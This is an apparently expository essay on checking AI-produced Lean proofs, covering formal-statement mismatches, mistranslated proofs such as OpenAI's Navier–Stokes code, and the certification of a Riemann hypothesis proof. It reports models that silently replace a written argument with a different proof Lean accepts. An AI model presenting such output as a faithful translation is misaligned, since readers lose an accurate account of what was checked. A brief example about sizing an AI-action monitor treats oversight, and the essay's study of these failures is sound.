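Pollack's answer is convincing as long as the reader can run the checker, but few people can run it on the largest proofs. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and warns that the current way of using external kernels won't scale to that size.

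A reader without such a machine has to take someone else's word that the check succeeded. Easwaran thought mathematicians try to keep this kind of evidence, testimony, out of proofs. Still, testimony is much stronger than a single author's word when many unconnected people report the same result, as dozens did for the Riemann proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A company that checks a proof only on its own machines and doesn't publish the code offers no such corroboration.

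## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Rerunning a check, however many times, can't show whether the formal statement is the one the author meant. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and the intended meaning is in a paper or in somebody's head. An author could write a second Lean version and prove the two equivalent, but someone would still have to compare one of them with the ordinary mathematics to judge whether it was right.

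Mismatches occur even in well-funded projects. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a manuscript in OpenAI's collection whose theorem requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, but someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would miss it. Tao has warned that a subtle error in a formal statement can let a prover establish it "on a technicality", particularly when AI writes both the statement and the proof.

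### How statements go wrong

Contradictory hypotheses are the most serious fault, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an example in a set of combinatorics problems used to test AI provers. The problem involved a sequence whose smallest period was N. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N and counts as a period of every sequence, since shifting a sequence by zero places changes nothing. No sequence could meet the hypotheses, so a prover could prove the conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

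Boundary cases also cause milder errors. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so an author who writes "for every natural number n" but means every positive one may make a true claim false. For example, 2ⁿ is even for every positive n, but 2⁰ = 1. If the formal statement instead leaves out a boundary case, the error is harder to notice, because the narrower statement is still true and can be proved.

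The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. "For every attack there is a monitor that catches it" is much weaker than "there is a monitor that catches every attack". The first could be true even if each attack needed its own monitor, which wouldn't help a developer who has to choose one monitor before knowing the attack.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI systems translate textbook statements into Lean, reports a related mistake. One textbook statement required a function to send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that some shrinkable loop exist for every loop in the region, not that the function send one to the other. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the requirement had no effect.

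Familiar symbols can also have unfamiliar meanings. Lean accepts all three of these:

```lean
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by rfl
example : (3 : ℕ) / 2 = 1 := by rfl
```

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, and division of natural numbers rounds down. These conventions are consistent and shorten many proofs, but they can change what a statement means.

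For instance, a nonempty set of invertible matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. An AI agent translated a textbook version of this without the word "invertible". Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity.

The convention almost made a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis false. The Riemann zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib's version has a value of about −0.977 there because its construction involves 1/0. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the formal statement David Loeffler first announced didn't exclude the point 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false.

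An author can also use the wrong definition without any visible sign in the code. Claude Opus 5.5 translated a formula for the number of different commutative groups with n elements into Lean. Lean compared the groups using its built-in multiplication on the numbers from 0 to n − 1 instead of each group's own operation, so they all looked the same and the count was always 1, even though there are two such groups with four elements.

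Qiu and colleagues collected 110 mismatched statements from real Lean projects. The most common fault was a wrong domain or assumption (48 statements), followed by a wrong formula or quantity (30). Only eight had a fault in the quantifiers.

### An aligned agent with no preferences

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) formalizes a basic theorem of decision theory in Lean and offers the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to a set of outcomes. If the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then it behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and preferred lotteries with a higher average utility.

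Write p ≽ q if the agent considers lottery p at least as good as q, and p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p. Two of the axioms matter here:

- Independence: if p ≻ q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves the strict preference.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and some other mixture is strictly worse.

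Li's Lean version of continuity has a weaker condition than the classical one. It requires p ≻ r but only p ≽ q ≽ r, so q may equal p. This looks harmless, and Li presents the Lean version as more precise.

Suppose an agent strictly prefers a cure to an outbreak. Let p and q both be the cure, and let r be the outbreak. The condition holds because the agent considers the cure at least as good as itself. The axiom then implies that some mixture of cure and outbreak is strictly better than a guaranteed cure. But independence implies that the guaranteed cure is strictly better than the mixture, because mixing the cure and the outbreak each with the cure, in the same proportion, preserves the agent's preference between them.

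So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms. The resulting theorem is not von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it is true, since giving every outcome a utility of 0 represents that agent's preferences, and a kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

One can expose the error by trying to prove that the axioms hold for an agent that ought to satisfy them, such as one that assigns the cure a utility of 1 and the outbreak a utility of 0. If p and q are both the cure and r is the outbreak, continuity requires a probability α below 1 for which the mixture's average utility, α, is greater than 1, which is impossible. Li writes that utility-based preferences satisfied all the axioms when tested, but the accompanying code proves only independence. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r would repair the axiom.

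An example showing that the axioms can be satisfied has to be an agent that the theorem is meant to cover. Just any agent that satisfies them wouldn't be enough, because the indifferent agent does.

The opposite test is to take an agent that ought to fail. Li then defines an AI with "aligned" preferences, which must satisfy a safety constraint: for every lottery that could lead to a catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI considers at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so an AI that wanted a catastrophe would satisfy the constraint.

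A second condition, which Li calls the deference principle, is backward. It requires the AI to consider p at least as good as q whenever everything the human ranks below p is also ranked below q. For a person with consistent preferences, this happens when q is at least as good as p. Testing the definition on two outcomes reveals the error. If the person prefers the cure to the outbreak, the AI must rank the outbreak at least as high as the cure. (This assumes that the human's preference relation and the AI's read in the same direction.)

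A library of statistical learning theory had a fault like the one in Li's continuity axiom. Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule learned from a sample works on new data, and its bounds could support a claim about how often a system fails. Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier version of one of the library's bounds, which covered a sequence of random quantities X₁, X₂, .... The bound assumed that Xₖ was known at time k and that its expected value, given everything known at time k, was zero. But the expected value of a known quantity is the quantity itself, so every Xₖ had to be 0. This excluded even the winnings of a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The developers fixed the bound by letting Xₖ become known at time k + 1.

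The library, FormalSLT, has strict rules for accepting machine-written code. Under the rules listed in *From Agents to Axioms*, the code must build successfully and pass both tests of proof hygiene and an audit of the axioms. A bound that applies only to zeros can meet all of these requirements.

### Reading less and testing more

To check what a theorem states, a person needs to read only the definitions in its statement and the definitions on which those depend. A badly named or pointless lemma in the proof can't change what the theorem states, and the kernel has still checked that the proof works. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that follows only the dependencies that can change the statement. The main theorem in a project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement, depends on 227 of the project's own items, and the tool leaves 14 to read. The method assumes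 that Mathlib's own definitions are correct.

Readers can miss errors in a formal definition because they tend to see the definition they expect. A sanity lemma, a simple theorem that should hold if the definitions are right, can catch what they miss. zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* gives an example from cryptography. The paper it formalizes concerns a protocol in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim about some data. The main theorem limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim. A verifier that rejected everything would satisfy this limit, so the project also proved that the verifier always accepts an honest prover. The post's author still says that complete confidence would require some worked examples, and that the project settled for comparing the code with the paper.

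Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a mechanical test for contradictory hypotheses. They replace the conclusion of a proved theorem with a meaningless one and run the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. This test can't find a fault like the one in Li's axioms, which don't contradict each other because an indifferent agent satisfies them all.

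Other programs look for concrete values that refute a statement, or for a division whose denominator could be zero. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checks on about 10,000 problem statements, they got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault. These figures aren't an error rate, because the statements include several versions of the same problems.

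Two people can also formalize the same statement separately and then try to prove the versions equivalent. If they succeed, neither of them probably made a careless slip, though both may have misread the paper in the same way. Failure is harder to interpret, because the versions may be equivalent even if no proof is found. Zhang and colleagues had a program compare 183 pairs of translations that their automatic review had accepted. It proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided.

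Translating the Lean statement back into prose helps readers who don't know Lean. The translator should not see the original statement or the comments in the code, since either could suggest the intended meaning. In Mei and Douglas's version, one model translates the code without comments and another compares the translation with the original statement.

This method failed on a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the origin. The Lean version required them all to be listed in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because some of the zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Each hypothesis sounds reasonable in English, and every model reviewer accepted the statement. Only the test with the meaningless conclusion caught the contradiction.

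### How well automatic review works

Qiu and colleagues tested models on 197 statements from 18 Lean projects. Each model received the informal claim, the Lean statement and the definitions behind it. The most accurate, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly when simply asked whether the Lean statement matched the informal claim. Its scores imply that it missed 21 of 110 mismatches and raised false alarms on 12 of 86 faithful statements. A longer prompt with instructions to compare them in detail reduced the misses to 8 of 109 but increased the false alarms to 39 of 85.

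The real miss rate may be higher. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, proposed the reference labels, and people reviewed only the doubtful cases, so a mismatch that both models tend to overlook could have the wrong label.

A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. With the longer prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected 101 statements, but a review by GPT-6 Astra found that its reasons agreed with the reference explanation in 92 of those cases. In one of the other nine, it used a false claim about algebra to dismiss the real mismatch and rejected the statement for a different reason. Fixing only the problem it reported would have left the real mismatch in place.

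Mei and Douglas combine model review with mechanical tests. Their method flags a statement if a model finds a mismatch, if numerical values contradict the statement, or if a test suggests that it is empty. The table compares this with a single review by GPT-5.5 on three collections of labeled statements:

| Collection | Wrong statements accepted: combined method | Wrong statements accepted: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged: combined method | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 |
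|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 5 of 289 | 28 of 289 | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 3 of 106 | 10 of 106 | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 14 of 204 | 26 of 204 | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method lets through far fewer wrong statements but also flags many more statements that are labeled correct. Experts reviewed those flags in the *Beyond Compilation* collection and found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms. In 43 of the defects, the textbook statement itself was wrong, so a faithful translation would have been wrong too. The numerical test raised no false alarms on *Beyond Compilation* or ProofNet. The test for contradictory hypotheses couldn't run on either collection because it needs finished proofs.

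Zhang and colleagues measured how often translations into Lean compile but don't faithfully express the original statement. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of 227 university-level statements, but two model reviewers accepted the translations as faithful for only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections among translations that compiled. On a separate sample from another system, people agreed with the automatic verdict in 54 of 59 cases.

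Newer models translate much better, so a rejection is now weaker evidence of a translation error. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by two newer models attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work. However, GPT-5.2 was clearly inconsistent, because it gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

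A reviewer's rejections become less reliable as unfaithful statements become rarer, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of faithful statements and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are correct. If 1% are unfaithful, only 8% of the rejections are correct. When about 11 out of 12 rejections are false alarms, people may stop investigating them and could miss an unfaithful statement that matters.

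A failed proof attempt can reveal a faulty formal statement that reviewers missed. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns textbooks into Lean and can also prove statements that others have formalized. The system failed on four of the 100 problems in FATE-H, an algebra benchmark. Investigating the failures showed that one of the formal statements was inconsistent and could not be proved. GPT-5.2 Pro and the other leading models the researchers tried had not detected the inconsistency.

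Errors that make a statement unprovable tend to be found this way, but errors that make it too weak can go unnoticed because they make the proof easier. An automatic prover succeeds sooner, and nobody has a reason to investigate. A surprisingly short proof of a hard theorem is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

### Fields without a shared library

Mathlib's definitions have survived years of use. If its definition of a prime number were wrong, somebody would have failed to prove a standard theorem about primes or would have proved something absurd. A new definition has not been tested in this way. A project that proves a theorem about overseeing AI systems usually supplies its own definitions of words such as "honest", "corrigible" and "catastrophic", and those definitions may have been used in only that one theorem.

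People also have more to read when a field is new. Yanahama and Sannai found that their tool removed an average of 94–99% of the items in three projects that consist mostly of proofs. It removed only 27.3% in a project on digital signatures that consists mostly of definitions.

This risk arises even with established mathematics if the library doesn't include it. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, had to build much of their subject's background from scratch, with AI agents writing the Lean. That background included Dudley's entropy integral theorem, a standard tool of the field that nobody had formalized in this form before.

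At least in that case, textbooks settled what the definitions should be. Two careful researchers may define a word like "corrigible" differently because they have different ideas of what it means. They can use Lean to help find out whether their definitions are equivalent, but not to decide which one a safety argument needs. They can make the choice easier to examine by publishing each definition with an agent that should satisfy it, one that shouldn't, and proofs that the first does and the second doesn't.

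## Whether a formal proof vouches for the written one

If a formal statement is faithful and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true. Readers often also conclude that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean code as "a formalisation of the argument". Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

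Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model asked to translate a written proof into Lean may find a different proof instead, which leaves the written argument unchecked.

### A wrong proof with a correct "translation"

Their simplest example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof: p has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1.

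The factorization is false, because p(0) = 1 but (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² = −1. The claim about the factors is false too, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. In fact 1 is the double root and −1 the single one:

(x + 1)(x − 1)² = (x + 1)(x² − 2x + 1) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

When x ≥ −1, the factor x + 1 is nonnegative, and a square is never negative, so the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right multiplicities. Such a proof can be short:

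```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
```

The `have` line states the factorization, and `ring` confirms it. A literal translation would have put `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` there, and `ring` would have failed. Someone who heard only that the proof had passed in Lean could still believe that −1 is the double root.

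A correct proof can also change when a model translates it into Lean. Another of their examples is a proof that, for a symmetric matrix A of real numbers, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof switches to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped this step and wrote the sum directly as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both arguments work, but Lean never checked the change of coordinates.

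The model is likely to make such substitutions because it revises its draft until Lean accepts it, whether or not the draft still follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, Lean will accept only a draft that departs from it.

Still, a formal proof is some evidence for the written one. Suppose that out of 100 written proofs, 80 are valid, 10 are invalid proofs of true statements, and 10 are invalid proofs of false statements. If a model finds formal proofs of all 90 true statements, a reader who keeps only the written proofs of those statements raises the share of valid proofs from 80% to 89%. This check can't detect the 10 invalid proofs that remain, because the statements they claim to prove are true.

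### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that a fluid with friction, initially at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can reach unbounded speeds in finite time while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. (The later result in Tao's ranking needs no outside force.) OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a large group of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

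Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with their closest counterparts in the Lean code. One concerns a smooth function F on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. Let N⁻¹F be the function with average zero whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m using bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean version requires bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so its estimate is weaker.

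The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, called a frequency. The paper's calculation goes as follows:

1. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F limit the wave at frequency k to a size of about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4).
2. Passing from F to N⁻¹F can enlarge that wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by a further factor of about (1 + |k|)^m.
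4. This leaves about 1/(1 + |k|)³, and the sum over all frequencies is finite.

The Lean proof uses a sum of inverse fourth powers instead of inverse cubes, which requires one more derivative of F. The paper's sum of inverse cubes is also finite, because the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r². The step that Lean didn't check therefore looks sound. Since F has derivatives of every order, the extra one matters only if a later step depends on how many are used.

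The other estimate belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. It limits the effect of the pressure difference between the solutions within a region of size R. Let B measure the difference between their velocities in the region, and let A measure how sharply that difference varies. With C a constant, the two bounds are:

| Version | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)] |
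| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)] |

The Lean version's bound contains A, but the paper's doesn't, and the paper's inequality relating A to B can't remove it. The paper's proof also cites a theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation and an inequality that controls a function by its gradient, which introduces A. Lean's acceptance of its proof therefore doesn't show whether the paper applies the cited theorem correctly.

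Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't show OpenAI's written proof to be right, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong. They consulted GPT-6 Astra, which took a little over three minutes to describe each difference between the written proof and the code. In their prompts they named the estimate and expressed concern about it, which could have led the model to report a fault that wasn't there, but they also compared the paper with the code themselves. They also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about fluids without friction, based only on preliminary checks.

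Their word for these differences, "mistranslation", implies that OpenAI had promised to translate the whole argument. OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, offers "formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers and then lists only the main theorems. If OpenAI promised to formalize only those theorems, it did not break that promise by proving them in a different way.

Differences of this kind also appear in other large projects. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared Anthropic's code with the papers it is based on. The code follows the classical strategy, but some intermediate results cover only the special curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error in either version.

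As Xena points out, the Lean code for around 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release doesn't state the main result of the corresponding paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4.

OpenAI and Lean's developers seem not to have replied publicly to Bastounis and colleagues. Other mathematicians have commented on the same habit of treating Lean code as a substitute for a paper. Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes Lean's new role as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and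 says it can't replace studying the argument.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. They argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem correctly in every case.

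Their example is a textbook that defines a number n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but n may not exist. For instance, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n.

Lean can accept a version of the remark anyway. Its library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code gives n = 0 and r = 1, and the algebra works. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark, because the book's r isn't a number.

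To know when to refuse, the translator has to know whether n exists. For any program, mathematicians can construct a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So n exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Suppose a device could tell whether any program stops on any given input. The translator could use it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. This search would find an input on which the program runs forever if there is one, but would never end if there is none. The theorem is that no other method using the device works in every case either.

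Longer chains of "for every" and "there is" in the definition make the question harder without limit. This is why they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem at a fixed level of this hierarchy.

The result assumes a translator that always answers correctly, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none exists. It also requires the translator to handle every possible text, including passages whose author gives no reason to think that n exists. A human referee couldn't settle every such passage either, and would ask the author for a proof. A translator can put that proof into Lean if the text contains one, and otherwise stop and report the gap.

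The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would have to say so in many cases. The theorem doesn't indicate how often this would happen with ordinary papers. It also doesn't explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes code, since there is nothing ambiguous about four derivatives. Those differences arose because the model only had to produce a proof that Lean would accept.

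### Translating ordinary proofs step by step

Attempts to translate ordinary texts into formal language give better evidence about those texts. Most research has focused on translating statements alone or on finding any formal proof, and Guo and colleagues note that far less has focused on translating whole proofs.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, tried this on 92 propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Their system, Pistis, divides a written proof into single assertions and matches each one to a formal step. The formal steps must follow the order of the written ones, and every proposition that Euclid cites must appear before the step that relies on it. A program checks the order, and human experts check that each formal step means the same as the written assertion. A model then fills in the details while a program checks the citations.

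If Pistis can't prove a step, it can try to prove that the step is false. It refuted a model-written proof that wrongly called an angle a right angle. The same approach would catch the faulty factorization of x³ − x² − x + 1, because x = 0 is a counterexample. In Euclid, the project marked 52 gaps, including two wrong citations. One passage bisected a line but cited the proposition about bisecting an angle.

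Mao and colleagues consider complete faithfulness unattainable because written proofs leave out steps that a formal proof has to supply, which is a simpler reason than undecidability. They aim instead for a close match and record what they added. Their success shows that useful translation is possible in elementary geometry with help from experts, but a paper of more than 160 pages on fluids would be a much harder test.

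Translation has also exposed an error in a recent research paper. Noam Zeilberger (2026) reported in December that Google DeepMind's formalization of one of his papers had revealed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The lemma was true, and he suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they believed it. The formalization helped because it came with a report of the faulty step, since a repaired Lean proof alone would have left the mistake in the paper.

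In spring 2026 Meta announced a larger translation, of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one book and couldn't find a single translated statement without a fatal error. Meta had reported success on 56% of that book's target statements. This is one reader's account of one book, but it is a strong reason not to rely on model reviewers alone.

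### What a safety argument takes from a paper

If a safety argument uses only the formally proved main theorem, a flaw in the written proof does no harm. But a developer may also use a lemma, a constant or a method from the paper, which the flaw could affect.

Suppose a paper's main theorem states that if a monitor checks n randomly chosen actions of an AI system, its chance of missing a persistent fault goes to zero as n grows. A lemma in the paper bounds that chance by e^(−n/10). The Lean code proves the same main theorem from a weaker lemma, whose bound is e^(−n/40). A developer who wants a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 reads the paper and has the monitor check 70 actions. For 70 actions, the Lean lemma guarantees only that the chance is at most about 17%. The monitor would have to check 277 actions for the Lean lemma to guarantee a chance below 1 in 1,000. The paper's lemma may well be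 true, but Lean's acceptance of the main theorem doesn't support it.

The remedy is to formalize every statement that the safety argument will use and link each formal version to its place in the text. In this example, the developer needs a formal version of the lemma with its constant. As with any formal statement, someone must check that it is faithful. They can also add it to the list of theorems that a tool such as *Comparator* must find in the code. It would be less work to take the constant from the Lean lemma and check 277 actions.

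A formal statement can also include a method. "Some training method makes honesty the winning strategy" is too weak for a developer who plans to use the paper's method. The developer should define that method in Lean and prove that it makes honesty the winning strategy. Any valid proof of this will do, even if it looks nothing like the written one.

A useful link gives the number and page of the result in a fixed version of the paper, and the name of the formal statement in a fixed version of the code. Asher does this for each comparison in the Fermat audit, so a reader can compare the two statements directly. Listing what the code leaves out also helps. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, another project on the Navier–Stokes equations, states that it proves certain solutions exist but claims no smoothness beyond its stated properties.

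When the formal and written proofs disagree, someone has to change one of them. For the wave estimate in OpenAI's paper, that would mean either formalizing the argument with four extra derivatives or changing four to five in the paper. Changing the paper would also require checking that every later step that uses the estimate still works.

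## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

When Levent Alpöge released his formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, readers had no full written proof to compare it with. He and Claude had drafted a 250,000-page version, but he chose not to publish it. He instead published an archive of 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive and found no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

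Nobody could referee this in the usual way. Eight days earlier, though, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions on the Xena blog for people to ask about any Lean code, particularly code that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement that took the questions in turn and certified the proof.

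### A statement older than the proof

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for any complex number s with real part above 1, and it has a standard extension to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

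Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis. In slightly different notation, it is:

```lean
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → (∀ k : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement is that if zeta is zero at z, and z is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of z is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, tests this statement by removing one condition at a time. If negative even numbers are allowed, the statement is false, because −2 is a counterexample. If 1 is allowed, Lean can prove that the new statement is equivalent to the original, because Mathlib assigns zeta a nonzero value at 1.

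*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), submitted 20 months before the proof appeared, described the formal statement. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit Alpöge's argument, and experts in Lean and number theory had already reviewed it. The certificate could come on the second day because the volunteers only had to confirm that the code proved a statement they already trusted. If Alpöge had supplied his own definition of the zeta function, somebody would first have had to read that definition and everything it depended on.

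Earlier, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof that the Riemann hypothesis was equivalent to another statement, "verified without sorry". Another user replied by quoting a comment in the code that called its zeta function a stub, meaning a placeholder, and a proof about a placeholder establishes nothing about the real zeta function.

The result can also be checked without relying on Mathlib's zeta function. Robin's inequality is the claim that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than c × n × ln(ln n), where c is a constant of about 1.781. At 5,040 itself it narrowly fails, because the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. Mathematicians have long known that the inequality holds for all n above 5,040 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields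 Robin's inequality in Lean, and that Comparator accepted the result. Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of zeta can read this statement about divisors and logarithms instead, and rely on the published proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Compiling the code

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors at MIT on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, the finishing time and the logs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported the same result the next day from servers at the University of Waterloo.

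According to the joint statement, dozens of people had by then compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Maier adds that one of them did so in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine. The result therefore did not depend on anything hidden outside the published files.

The export takes up about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland put it online with a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can now check the proof without compiling it.

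The result of checking a proof can depend on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* asked Buzzard's questions about 26 Lean files that support claims on the site. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, although nobody had changed them. Eight theorems in three other files now depended on an extra standard axiom, because Lean had started to use a different library proof of a basic fact about numbers. All the theorems were still true, but a reader who followed the site's instructions would have got results that contradicted its pages.

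### Matching the proof to the statement

An altered copy of Mathlib could have given `riemannZeta` a simpler meaning. Sutherland ruled this out by checking that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

Volunteers also wrote the challenge file that Comparator needs, and that file imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a new mode of con-leche, which does the same matching with different code, both found that the release contained a proof of the statement in that file. The axiom report listed only Lean's three standard axioms.

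### Ruling out a kernel bug

The summer's soundness bugs were a reason to ask whether the proof exploited another one. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual front-end checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Using them is legitimate, but the Collatz "disproof" had also reached the kernel without those checks.

Sutherland ran several checkers. These were the results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

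| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Compiled files, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel, normal and "paranoid" versions | Full export | Still running |
| Nanoda | Full export | Accepted, in 28 minutes |
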